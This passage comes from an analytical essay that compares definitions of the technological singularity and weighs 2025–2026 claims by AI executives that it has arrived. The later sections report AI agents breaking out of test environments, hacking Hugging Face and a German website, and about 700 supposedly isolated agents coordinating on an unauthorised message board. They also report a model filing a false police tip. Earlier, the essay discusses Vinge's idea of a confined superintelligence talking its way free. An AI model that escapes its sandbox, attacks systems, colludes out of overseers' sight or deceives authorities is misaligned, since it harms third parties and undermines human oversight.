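McCluskey suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it doesn't sound infinite, though he worried about its religious associations. The word also suggests that somebody rises to a higher state, so it poorly describes a future in which machines kill everyone, a possibility that Vinge's singularity includes.

"Intelligence explosion" has the most support. Tyler recommends it as Good's original term, Dvorsky prefers it, and it is the sense of "singularity" that the forum LessWrong mainly discusses, according to its wiki. The term names a mechanism, so people can ask whether that mechanism works. But it excludes other things people mean by "singularity", such as the creation of a superhuman machine that never builds another. It also has several meanings, so anyone who predicts "no intelligence explosion" has to say which of the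 kinds in Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* they mean.

"Takeoff" is useful for describing speed and avoids any suggestion of infinity, but it doesn't specify the cause. A takeoff could be fast because people made one large advance, with no machine improving itself, and self-improvement could be gradual. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI safe, has predicted a slow takeoff while also thinking an intelligence explosion very likely. The term also conveys little about the outcome, so on its own it doesn't indicate whether people would understand or control what came next.

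Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used the phrase "AI exponential". Unlike most of the alternatives, it names a trend that people can measure today. But an exponential curve has no special point, so the phrase leaves out the turning point, the one thing all five definitions share. It would also be inaccurate if growth turned out to be faster or slower than exponential.

Tyler also suggests "revolution", since historians already speak of agricultural and industrial revolutions. He points out that uniqueness doesn't make something a singularity, because the Second World War and the moon landings were unique and nobody calls them that. "Intelligence revolution" is easy to understand and doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite. But it favours Chaisson's view, because it suggests that the coming change will be one more in a series. Anyone who thinks the change will be unlike all the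 earlier ones would need to say so separately.

Some authors have stopped using the word. Bostrom, who had sorted its meanings in 1998, opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by saying that the book was not about the "miscellaneous notions" that go by the name. Avoiding the word works well in a book about one of those notions, but it is less helpful for discussing how several of them are connected.

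### A name for things that may come together

The connection between the ideas behind the definitions is the best reason to keep the word. Superhuman minds might well speed up research, fast research would be harder to keep up with, and unfamiliar minds might make the results harder to foresee. Transpolitica defends a definition that combines several such elements, with unpredictability as the fourth. It answers the worry that unpredictability makes urgency pointless by saying that people can expect profound changes without knowing which ones. That is right, as long as the unpredictability is not the strict kind.

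We use many words in this way. The "Industrial Revolution" covers steam engines, factories, the growth of cities and a lasting rise in output. Historians disagree about when it began and which part was essential, but they still use the term because listing all the parts every time would be tiresome. Similarly, doctors may name a syndrome, a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, before they know the cause. They were using the name AIDS in 1982, a year before researchers in Paris isolated the virus responsible.

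With a word of this kind, Bostrom's question has a simple answer. If two features arrive and the third doesn't, we can call it an incomplete singularity and say what was missing. But nobody may then use the word as a step in an argument. A patient with most of the symptoms of a syndrome may lack the last one, so the doctor has to check. Likewise, knowing that machines had overtaken people and that progress was extremely fast wouldn't show that the future had become unpredictable, even if it seemed natural to call the situation a singularity. This rule would block the five-step argument above without requiring anyone to give up the word.

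One weakness of the comparison is that doctors had seen patients, whereas nobody has observed several singularities and noticed the same features occurring together. The cluster is itself a forecast, and it could be wrong. Superhuman machines might arrive in one decade and very fast growth fifty years later, with people foreseeing both quite well. In that case, the word might fall out of use, as "dropsy" did. Doctors once considered dropsy, a swelling caused by trapped fluid, a disease in its own right. After learning that failing hearts, kidneys and livers could each cause it, they began to name the organ instead.

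## What each definition predicts, compared on six imagined futures

Applying all five definitions to the same six imagined futures shows how far the definitions disagree. Each future below has some features of a singularity and lacks others.

- Faster inventors: human inventors with better tools double the pace of change every decade, and nobody builds a superhuman mind.
- Slow absorption: a superhuman machine appears, but its inventions enter people's lives over a hundred years, and people adjust to each one.
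- The explained month: machines go from human level to superintelligence in a month, explaining every step, and people stay in charge.
- The enclave: machines on a remote island advance beyond anyone's understanding and leave ordinary life alone.
- The plateau: invention runs out at a high level of comfort, without any superhuman mind.
- The levelled curve: output grows hyperbolically for decades, as if it would become infinite at a definite date, and then levels off.

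| Future | Adaptation | Horizon | Irrelevance | Superintelligence | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster inventors | Yes, unless adjustment speeds up as much | No | No | No | No |
| Slow absorption | No | Depends how far ahead people must see | Only if people lose control | Yes, unless it has to be fast | No |
| The explained month | Depends how quickly people release the inventions | Yes if surprise is enough, no if people must fail to understand | No | Yes | No |
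| The enclave | No | Yes | Yes, as Separation | Yes, unless it has to affect people | No |
| The plateau | No | No | Yes, as Exhaustion | No | No |
| The levelled curve | Depends how high it goes | No | Only if it levels off because invention runs out | Only if superhuman minds drive it | Yes if a broken trend counts, no if infinity must arrive |

Where a verdict has a condition attached, the definition leaves something open. No future counts as a singularity on all five definitions.

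### Fast human inventors and slow machines

In the Faster inventors future, progress speeds up at Kurzweil's rate, but without the machines he predicts. In the questions and answers accompanying *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil reckons that at this rate the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 pace. People would fall behind unless the speed at which they adjusted also doubled every decade, and it is hard to see how schools, courts and elections could do that. This future is therefore a singularity under the Adaptation definition.

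This future isn't a singularity under the other definitions, because there are no superhuman minds, a pace that doubles every decade is only exponential, and human inventors still work for human customers. The Horizon definition comes closest to being met. Suppose people can foresee a fixed amount of progress, which at first is the next 30 years' worth. After ten years of doubling they can see 22 years ahead, after thirty years 9, and after fifty years just under 3. The distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the latest date they can foresee keeps moving later. Someone who requires only that the future be less knowable than it used to be could still call this a singularity.

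Slow absorption, which resembles the surge Max More expected, reverses two of these verdicts. It fails the Adaptation definition because people keep up, but a mind greater than human exists, which was enough for Vinge. Anyone who requires Runaway would not call it a singularity, because a century gives people plenty of time to respond.

The Irrelevance verdict is less obvious. The inventions reach people, which rules out Separation, but a century is long enough for people to hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back, and they could adjust comfortably to every step of this Disempowerment. The Horizon verdict depends on how far ahead forecasts have to work. Someone living a year before the machine appears might foresee its first decade fairly well but have no idea about its ninth.

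### Superhuman minds that explain themselves, and ones that don't

The explained month is a singularity on any version of the Superintelligence definition, since the machines overtake people and then leave them far behind. It meets the Horizon definition if that requires only that nobody foresaw the steps, but not if it requires that people can't understand them, because people understand each step once it is explained. In his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge imagined a similar future without the explanations. A willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities would grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The result would be "a new universe we never really understood", which meets the Horizon definition on either reading.

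A person who listened for eight hours a day for a month would hear only 240 hours of explanation, so either the steps are few or different people have to learn different parts. Adjusting to an invention can also take longer than understanding it. A surgeon might grasp in an afternoon why a machine operates better than she does, and still need years to find other work. But people are in charge, so they could release the inventions slowly. If they did, this future would turn into slow absorption after the first month, and nobody would fall behind.

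People staying in charge may be the least plausible part of the story. If the machines think a million times faster than people, they do more than 80,000 years of thinking in the month. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by very slow keepers. The prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. If that happened, the Irrelevance verdict could change to yes, as Disempowerment. This applies only if the machine wants to get out, which a willing slave would not.

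The enclave future is not a singularity under the Adaptation definition, because people have nothing to adjust to. It is one under the Horizon definition, because nobody outside the enclave can understand what the machines are doing. But people's forecasts about their own lives still come true, so the Horizon definition needs to specify what has become unforeseeable. The enclave qualifies only if that means technology rather than human life.

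The enclave also meets the Irrelevance definition as Separation. It meets the full definition only if people also couldn't redirect the research, for example by cutting off the island's electricity. The Superintelligence verdict depends on what "the consequences that follow" means, because the machines have overtaken people but this has made no difference to anyone else. The Finite-time verdict is no because the description includes no quantity heading for infinity.

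### Two ways of levelling off

The plateau counts as a singularity only under the Exhaustion reading of the Irrelevance definition. People clear any backlog of adjustments, and the future becomes easier to foresee. The plateau may not last, because if superhuman minds are possible and useful, a society without them still has something important left to invent. Vinge reports that Stent, who predicted an end to progress, accepted that transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast. The plateau can last only if such minds are impossible or pointless, or if nobody ever manages to build one.

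The levelled curve is the hardest case for the Finite-time definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that a hyperbola can be a good model, even though it fails later, if it fits a large part of the rise better than an equally simple curve.

How much the date matters depends on where the ceiling is. Take the earlier example, in which growth starts at 2% a year and the curve becomes infinite in year 50, and make growth slow down as output x approaches a ceiling K:

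dx/dt = 0.02 × x² × (1 − x/K).

The underlying hyperbola gives the same date, year 50, whether K is 100 times the starting output or 5 times. If K is 100 times, output is about 8 times its starting level in year 45 and 99 times in year 54. Output never becomes infinite, but year 50 falls in the middle of an enormous change, so the formula was a useful warning. If K is 5 times, growth peaks at 2.5% a year in about year 44, and nobody notices anything special around year 50.

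The ceiling also determines the Adaptation verdict. People would very likely fall behind if output grew twelvefold in nine years, but growth of 2.5% a year is ordinary. The Horizon verdict is no for the future as described, because a forecaster could use the curve to predict output for decades. That verdict might change if nobody could foresee what the output would consist of.

### Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045

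These differences affect how to read published forecasts. In 1993, Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030. He used calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. Kurzweil's date is 2045. The two forecasts are for different events, so they don't show that Kurzweil expected the same thing at least fifteen years later.

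Vinge was predicting when the first greater-than-human intelligence would appear, by any route. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then far surpass it, but when asked whether that was the Singularity, he answered, "No, that's just the precursor." For him, the Singularity comes when progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Penguin, the publisher of one of his later books, also puts superintelligent AI first, in the 2030s, and the Singularity by 2045.

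| Event | Vinge in 1993 | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence greater than human appears | Between 2005 and 2030: the singularity | About 2030: the precursor |
| Human life changes beyond recognition | Soon afterwards, perhaps within days or months | 2045: the Singularity |

On Vinge's definition, the two forecasts nearly agree. They disagree about how long the second event takes to follow the first, which Vinge thought might be a day or two and Kurzweil puts at about fifteen years. This is hard to see from the headline dates, 2030 and 2045, because they are for different events, so averaging them to get 2037 would not give a forecast of either one.

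Kurzweil's date also depends on a threshold that he chose. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he put the computing power of all human brains together at 10²⁶ calculations per second, and expected the world to build that much new computing power every year by the early 2030s. He didn't think this was a profound enough expansion of intelligence to count as the Singularity. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected yearly production to be a billion times larger. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billion should be the right number, or why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough.

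The choice of threshold changes the date by years. If computing power grows at a steady rate from 2032 to 2045, a threshold of a thousand times all human brains gives a date of about 2036, and a million times gives about 2041. For that, computing power would have to double about every five months. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil gives for information technology in general, it would reach the billionfold threshold in the 2060s.

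Kurzweil has kept the date but described the event in different ways, which could come true independently of each other. In the questions and answers, he illustrates it with the power of the machines created in 2045. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he stood by his forecast, now describing it as a merger of people with AI (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*).

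Vinge's range also depended on computing power, and he acknowledged how little anyone knew. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others had suggested that single neurons do far more than most people assume, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take 15 years, until 2007, and closing the larger one would take 50, until 2042. That 35-year spread is wider than the difference between Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates.

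Transpolitica considers extrapolating computing power a poor way to date the singularity. Software doesn't improve along a smooth curve, a single breakthrough can change the pace, and progress needs a stable society. It recommends instead giving the probability that the singularity will have arrived by a certain year. This is an improvement, but people still need to know which event the probability describes.

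### Four practical differences

The definitions also differ in how useful they are to someone preparing for a singularity, who needs to know what to watch, whether anyone would recognise the event, whose predicted date matters and what to do about it.

| Definition | What to measure | Could people tell at the time? | One date for everyone? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Adjustments people haven't finished | They could tell that they were behind, but not that they would stay behind | No, each group has its own | Slow change down or speed adjustment up |
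| Horizon | How far ahead forecasts come true | Not until the forecasts fall due | No, some people see further than others | Keep forecasting, and choose plans that work in many futures |
| Irrelevance | Whether technology reaches people, and whether they can redirect it | Perhaps not | No, it may happen to some groups first | Secure people's control and their share |
| Superintelligence | Machines' abilities against those of the best people | Yes, if someone tests the machines properly | Yes, once people agree what counts | Make the first machines safe |
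| Finite-time | A quantity and its growth rate | They could see the trend, but not be sure it would last | One for each quantity | Find out what will stop the trend |

### What to watch

Writers on the singularity have measured many kinds of acceleration. Eden's list includes intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic growth and the flow of energy through matter. These all measure what technology does, so they cannot show whether people are falling behind or losing control. Showing that would require counting things like the products on sale that regulators have not yet written rules for, or the times a public vote changed what laboratories worked on.

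Vinge suggested that ideas becoming ordinary more quickly would be a sign of the singularity. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to spread through the culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. Even if ideas were spreading faster, that could mean people were adapting faster, so it isn't clear evidence for the Adaptation definition.

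In his 2005 slides, Vinge also listed evidence that would count against a singularity: the failure of large software projects, weak demand for faster computers, and software too poor to help design new ones. He suggested that these failures might occur because the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, software would then improve by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in what people can do with it.

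For the Finite-time definition, the most informative measurement may be how long one round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't become infinite at a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If every new generation of machines takes six months to design and build, there are only twenty generations in ten years, and twenty improvements, however large, produce a finite result. A fast-rising curve would therefore be poor evidence that growth will become infinite if the rounds were not getting shorter.

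Deciding what counts as an improvement is also hard. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas could start from 722, 719 or 372.

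### Whether anyone would notice

The Superintelligence definition names an event, but it may still be hard to apply at the time. Vinge thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Somebody would have to test the machine to find out whether it was superintelligent. In a soft takeoff, machines might pass the best people at one skill after another, and observers could agree about every test result but disagree about the day superintelligence arrived.

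Under the Horizon definition, people who have lost the ability to forecast ten years ahead may take a decade to find out, because a ten-year forecast can't fail until the ten years are nearly up. Disempowerment can stay hidden for longer. People who are content with what the machines are doing have no reason to try to change it, so they won't discover that they can't until they want something else. People in the enclave might never learn that anything had happened.

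The Finite-time definition lets people calculate a date in advance, but they can't easily tell whether growth is heading for it. Li and colleagues studied a model in which AI improves in separate steps that arrive at random, but more often as the AI gets better. By their formula, with their illustrative growth figures and steps of 10% each, an ideal observer must see about 29 steps to distinguish this from steady exponential growth with a 5% risk of error either way. By then, about two thirds of the expected time before the explosion has passed. This observer sees every step, knows how often steps came at the start and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be.

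In the same model, if each step doubles the machines' ability, the typical error in forecasting the remaining time stays at a little over a third of the expected wait, however short that wait becomes. The error is nearly four months when the expected wait is ten months, and nearly four days when it is ten days. The observer would always be quite unsure whether there was still time for one more precaution.

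### Whose date?

Only Superintelligence in the sense of Overtaking comes close to having a single date for the whole world. If a laboratory builds a superhuman mind, the date it was built is the same for everyone, including people who hear about it years later. But people can agree on that date only if they agree on which abilities count. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, so a definition that counted single skills would give a different date for each.

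The Adaptation and Horizon definitions give different dates for different people. A programmer may fall behind years before a plumber does, and an expert may foresee developments that surprise everyone else. Irrelevance can also happen in stages, as one country loses control of its research while another keeps it. In these cases, the question "when is the singularity?" is incomplete unless it specifies a person or place.

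The Finite-time definition gives a separate date for each quantity. Population had one date and world output has others, and they need not coincide. Li and colleagues show that if a forecaster is sure that growth feeds on itself, but can't rule out that it does so only very weakly, the average wait for the explosion can be infinite even though the explosion is certain. Such a forecaster would do better to give the date by which the explosion has a 50% chance of having happened.

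### What to do about it

People who accept the Adaptation definition can lengthen the time between changes or shorten the time each adjustment takes. Ord mentions several restrictions on self-improving AI, including limits on how much its abilities may increase per month and mandatory pauses at certain levels. These would give people time to adjust, but they wouldn't help much in the faster-inventors future, where the changes come from human beings. Retraining and quicker rule-making would help more there.

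The Horizon definition in its strict form gives no reason to do anything, as Bostrom pointed out. In its milder forms, it favours robust plans. Transpolitica gives the example of a nuclear bomb that radioactive decay will set off at an unpredictable moment. People nearby still know enough to leave. A robust plan can be the better choice even if its highest possible reward is lower. Suppose one plan gains 10 if a forecast is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, while another gains 4 either way. The first plan is better on average only if the forecast is more than 80% likely to be right. Few forecasts about superhuman minds deserve that much confidence.

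On the Irrelevance definition, timing matters most, because people can bargain only while others still need them. They should bargain for a share of new inventions on the Separation reading, and for the power to change what the machines do on the Disempowerment reading. Neither would help with the plateau, where there is nothing new to share or redirect.

The Superintelligence definition puts the focus on the first machines, because they may shape everything that follows. Vinge thought that physical confinement would fail and that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He expected competition to defeat bans too, because somebody else would simply build the machines first. That is too sweeping as a claim about technology in general, since bans on human cloning have largely held, although breaking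 them offered no military advantage.

Vinge's preferred alternative was to improve human minds along with the machines, but one of his reviewers warned that this could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge later recommended that the research be public and that as many people as possible share the benefits. He also liked Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them, though he conceded that it was hard to say what a superior would gain by following it.

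A policy that is good under one definition can be bad under another. Suppose a government gives everyone an AI assistant that reads the new rules, learns the new tools and makes the necessary decisions. People then adjust faster, which helps prevent a singularity under the Adaptation definition. But they also stop making those decisions themselves, which is how Disempowerment might begin.

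## Whether it has already happened

Others said that the singularity had already happened long before Musk and Altman made that claim. In 1998 Chislenko thought most people had reached it, since hardly anyone could foresee how civilisation would develop. The statistician Cosma Shalizi dated it much earlier, writing in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that it was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918.

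### The long nineteenth century

Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he backed it with a checklist of expected features of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict it. The changes disoriented people and transformed how they lived and thought. People also built markets and bureaucracies, which he described as vast, inhuman systems for processing information that kept expanding and operated without regard for the people inside them.

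This is a strong case on the Horizon and Adaptation definitions. Hardly anyone in 1750 could have foreseen a world of railways and telegraphs, and many people who lived through the change couldn't keep up with it. The case is weaker on the other definitions. Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", which rules out the Superintelligence definition for anyone who takes "minds" literally. Exponential growth rules out the Finite-time definition. The Irrelevance definition doesn't fit either, because people could still redirect events, as the British Parliament did in 1833 when it limited children's working hours in textile mills.

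In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. This answers Shalizi under the Adaptation definition if a singularity requires a backlog that never clears, but not under the Horizon definition, because learning to govern factories by 1900 didn't help anyone in 1750 foresee them.

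The dates are also open to dispute. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reprinted Shalizi's post, divides the transformation into stages from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. The second stage ends almost a century after Shalizi's singularity. Anyone who accepts either version has to treat AI as a later singularity or as part of the same one.

### What Musk, Hassabis and Altman have said

In January 2026 Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse reports that he compared it to an event horizon, because nobody can turn back. That summer he gave a different reason, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*: "AI is already superhuman at many things." Neither reason is enough to show that a singularity has happened, since many changes are irreversible, including the invention of writing, and a pocket calculator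 is superhuman at many kinds of arithmetic. His second reason comes closest to the Superintelligence definition, but that definition requires AI to be superhuman at nearly everything.

At Davos that month, Hassabis called Musk's claim "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Four months later he ended Google's developer conference by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated whether to use the line, according to Albergotti's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (2026). Hassabis has explained the word "singularity" in two ways. Albergotti reports that he applied it to the present era, while Bonifield's *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?* (2026) reports that he used it as another name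 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October he expected it in two to three years, the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported. If the singularity is the arrival of AGI, by his account it hasn't happened, and "foothills" is a fair description. But a machine that only matches people would not meet the Superintelligence definition, so his singularity could arrive before Vinge's.

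Altman's 2025 essay is long enough to check against all five definitions.

| Definition | What Altman wrote in June 2025 | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | People "are capable of adapting to almost anything" | No |
| Horizon | The discoveries of 2035 are hard to imagine, but most of the path ahead "is now lit" | Only in the mildest sense |
| Irrelevance | People will go on making things for one another, and AI will be limited by their good ideas | No |
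| Superintelligence | Humanity is "close to building" it | Not yet |
| Finite-time | Progress follows "one smooth curve", an exponential one | No |

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" described a future that had not yet fully met any of the definitions. A gentle transition could still qualify, because Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff lasting years. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's version with Kurzweil's, which involves an unmistakable break, but a gradual change can also divide the time before it from the time after.

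Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true from every point on the curve. Something that doubles every ten years will gain as much in the next ten as it has gained in its whole history, whether the year is 1900 or 2025. The curve is therefore no reason to say that the singularity started at one time rather than another. Only superintelligence could be a turning point, and Altman placed that in the future. Without it, he had changed the meaning of "singularity" from a turning point to a long period of fast progress.

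Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in July 2026, in a podcast interview that its host, Ti Morse, titled "How to Start a Startup". Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. But in the words Zahn quotes, Altman said only that he and his colleagues had reached the moment they used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch. A year earlier he had been more exact, calling researchers' use of AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and adding that this is different from an AI that updates its own code without help. If he still meant what he wrote in the essay, the phrase he used in December 2026, "on the eve", was more accurate than the "in" he used in July.

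### Two replies, and what has happened since

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of these executives had defined the word, then tried several definitions himself. By his account, people had not merged with machines, and they still controlled AI because they could switch it off. He also argued that machines could not far surpass every human at everything, as Good's definition requires. He judged that existing AI could do at most two of ten tasks that a machine as good as the best people should manage.

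Altman's remark came just after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus called this a drill because a person had started the test with the usual safeguards off. Later findings make that description less convincing. The evaluator METR investigated in August 2026 and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had planned. In September, Marcus (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Egregious Pattern of Misconduct* that OpenAI's software had also hacked a German website, and that the company had apparently known for weeks without reporting it.

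His point about switching AI off has held up better, since OpenAI did shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But people have to notice a problem before they can stop it. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

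Marcus also pointed to companies that were rehiring people after replacing them with AI. This shows that AI was worse or more expensive than those companies had hoped, which is some evidence that machines cannot do everything. It is poor evidence about whether the Adaptation definition has been met, because a company that has to rehire people it laid off may have failed to keep up.

Riemer and Peter (2026) used a stricter test in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They attributed to Vinge a "precise meaning" in which machines surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. Vinge was less precise, but most people who use the Superintelligence definition would accept both conditions.

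They argued that today's AI fails the self-improvement part because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unchanged afterwards. This is right about the model but doesn't settle the question, because Good's machine only has to design a better machine, which it can do without changing itself.

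AI can also improve the software around a model whose weights never change. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, describes a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrote its own code and kept the versions that worked. Over 80 rounds, its score on a programming test rose from 20% to 50%, an average compound gain of just over 1% a round. The improvements still worked when researchers replaced the underlying model with a different one. Riemer and Peter accept that AI can do this, but object that people start every such loop. That was still true in August, when Axios reported that humans choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. This matters less than it sounds, because a loop that people start can still lead to an intelligence explosion.

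Their objection to the word "surpass" is that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI does better than nearly everyone at drafting a contract and fails at things any child can do. This is a fair description of 2026. But the objection would lose its force if those failures disappeared, because we wouldn't need a single scale to compare AI with people if AI did better at every task.

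Finally, they say that AI has only the goals people give it. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, made the same objection. None of the five definitions requires machines to have their own goals, and Vinge's "willing slave" would have no goals that conflicted with its owner's.

### Are people keeping up?

Computer security is one of the few areas where people can measure both how fast a change happens and how fast people respond. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency fixes for two serious flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. In this case the defenders kept up. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported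 large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Governments have responded more slowly than AI has improved. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The attack on Hugging Face had happened almost five months earlier. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown to about two and a half times its earlier length between the attack and the Reuters report. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted by Axios, thinks that democracies, economies and legal systems were not built to absorb AI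 at this speed.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published in October, found that 64% of American adults agreed with its title and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. But people can dislike the pace and still keep up with it. Altman wrote in 2025 that most of us were already "pretty used to" AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people are used to it only in the sense that they mostly ignore it, and that even he hadn't had time to learn what the latest models could do. Ignoring an invention is harmless if people can do without it, but if they later lose their jobs because of it, they were already falling behind while they ignored it.

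The Adaptation definition is therefore partly met. Some institutions are behind, but nobody has shown that most people are, or that they will stay behind. The case that it has been met would be stronger if attackers regularly used new flaws before anyone could repair them, or if each investigation started further behind the technology than the last. It would be weaker if regulators began to respond within weeks.

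### Dates that keep moving closer

Careful people still publish forecasts with dates in them, which they would stop doing if nobody could see ahead. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. Its forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. That is a wide range for a period of at most fourteen months, but it is still a forecast. In his essay, Altman also expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and the 3SUM algorithm is a clear example of such an insight.

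The dates are moving, however. In June Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, or around the middle of 2030. By October he expected it in two to three years, or around the spring of 2029, more than a year earlier. Vinge's wall would stay in place as people approached it and Chislenko's horizon would recede, whereas this date is moving towards them. Most of these forecasts also give a date for the arrival of a certain kind of machine but much less detail about life afterwards, which is where Vinge thought foresight would fail.

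Mathematics is the best place to test whether people can still understand what machines discover. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, complains in his blog post *The Singularity* (8 December 2026) that most of the new material is vast amounts of code, written for the proof-checking program Lean, that people can't read. Almost everyone, he says, has to wait for those with the best AI agents to turn it into something readable. He finds it hard to imagine what mathematical research will be like from now on.

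Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s. Within a week, Daniel Lowengrub had worked through the proof and posted an explanation. He told Woit's readers that the beauty of the approach had surprised him.

The Horizon definition is not met in its strict form. Its mildest form requires only that the future be less knowable than it used to be, which is the case in mathematics and perhaps in AI research. Stronger evidence would be one-year forecasts that did no better than guesses, or an important proof that the best mathematicians still couldn't explain after several years of trying with AI's help.

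### A billion users

The Irrelevance definition is the easiest to judge on two of its three readings. Separation requires most people to live as if the new technology didn't exist, but OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Exhaustion requires useful invention to run out, which plainly hasn't happened.

It is harder to say whether disempowerment has happened. People at the AI companies still choose what to work on, and they can still stop. In September, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). But those people are a tiny part of humanity. Woit hopes that the companies will now leave mathematicians alone and "concentrate on destroying other fields", which suggests he doesn't expect to be consulted. Axios describes a start-up, Discovery Loop,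 that aims eventually to automate machine learning research, beginning with improvements to its own systems.

So the definition is not met, although a few thousand employees have more say over the research than most people do. On the Disempowerment reading, it would be met if a company or government ordered a line of research to stop and the research continued anyway.

### Greater than human at mathematics

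In March 2025 the best AI models could complete, half the time, software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, METR put the figure for publicly available models at up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. If the figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. But long tasks aren't always hard, and many people of ordinary ability can do a job for a year. Skilled people are also usually some way below Vinge's standard, which was the best human minds.

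The mathematical results come closer to it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof, obtained with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 4 December OpenAI announced that it had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture, about four-dimensional shapes. Three days later Alpöge announced solutions to many of the major problems in number theory. Woit concluded that "for the very narrow field of pure math research, we've now hit" the singularity, and guessed that many other fields would see a fizzle instead.

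The mathematician Yiannis Sakellaridis disagreed in a comment below the post. Alpöge's latest announcement had come without proofs, so nobody could judge it yet. Sakellaridis guessed that the main step extended ideas human mathematicians had already developed, and if so, he thought, we are "very far from the singularity, if that means AI research autonomy". He and Woit don't necessarily disagree about what the machines have done, because Woit is asking whether machines have overtaken people, while Sakellaridis is asking whether machines can do research without people.

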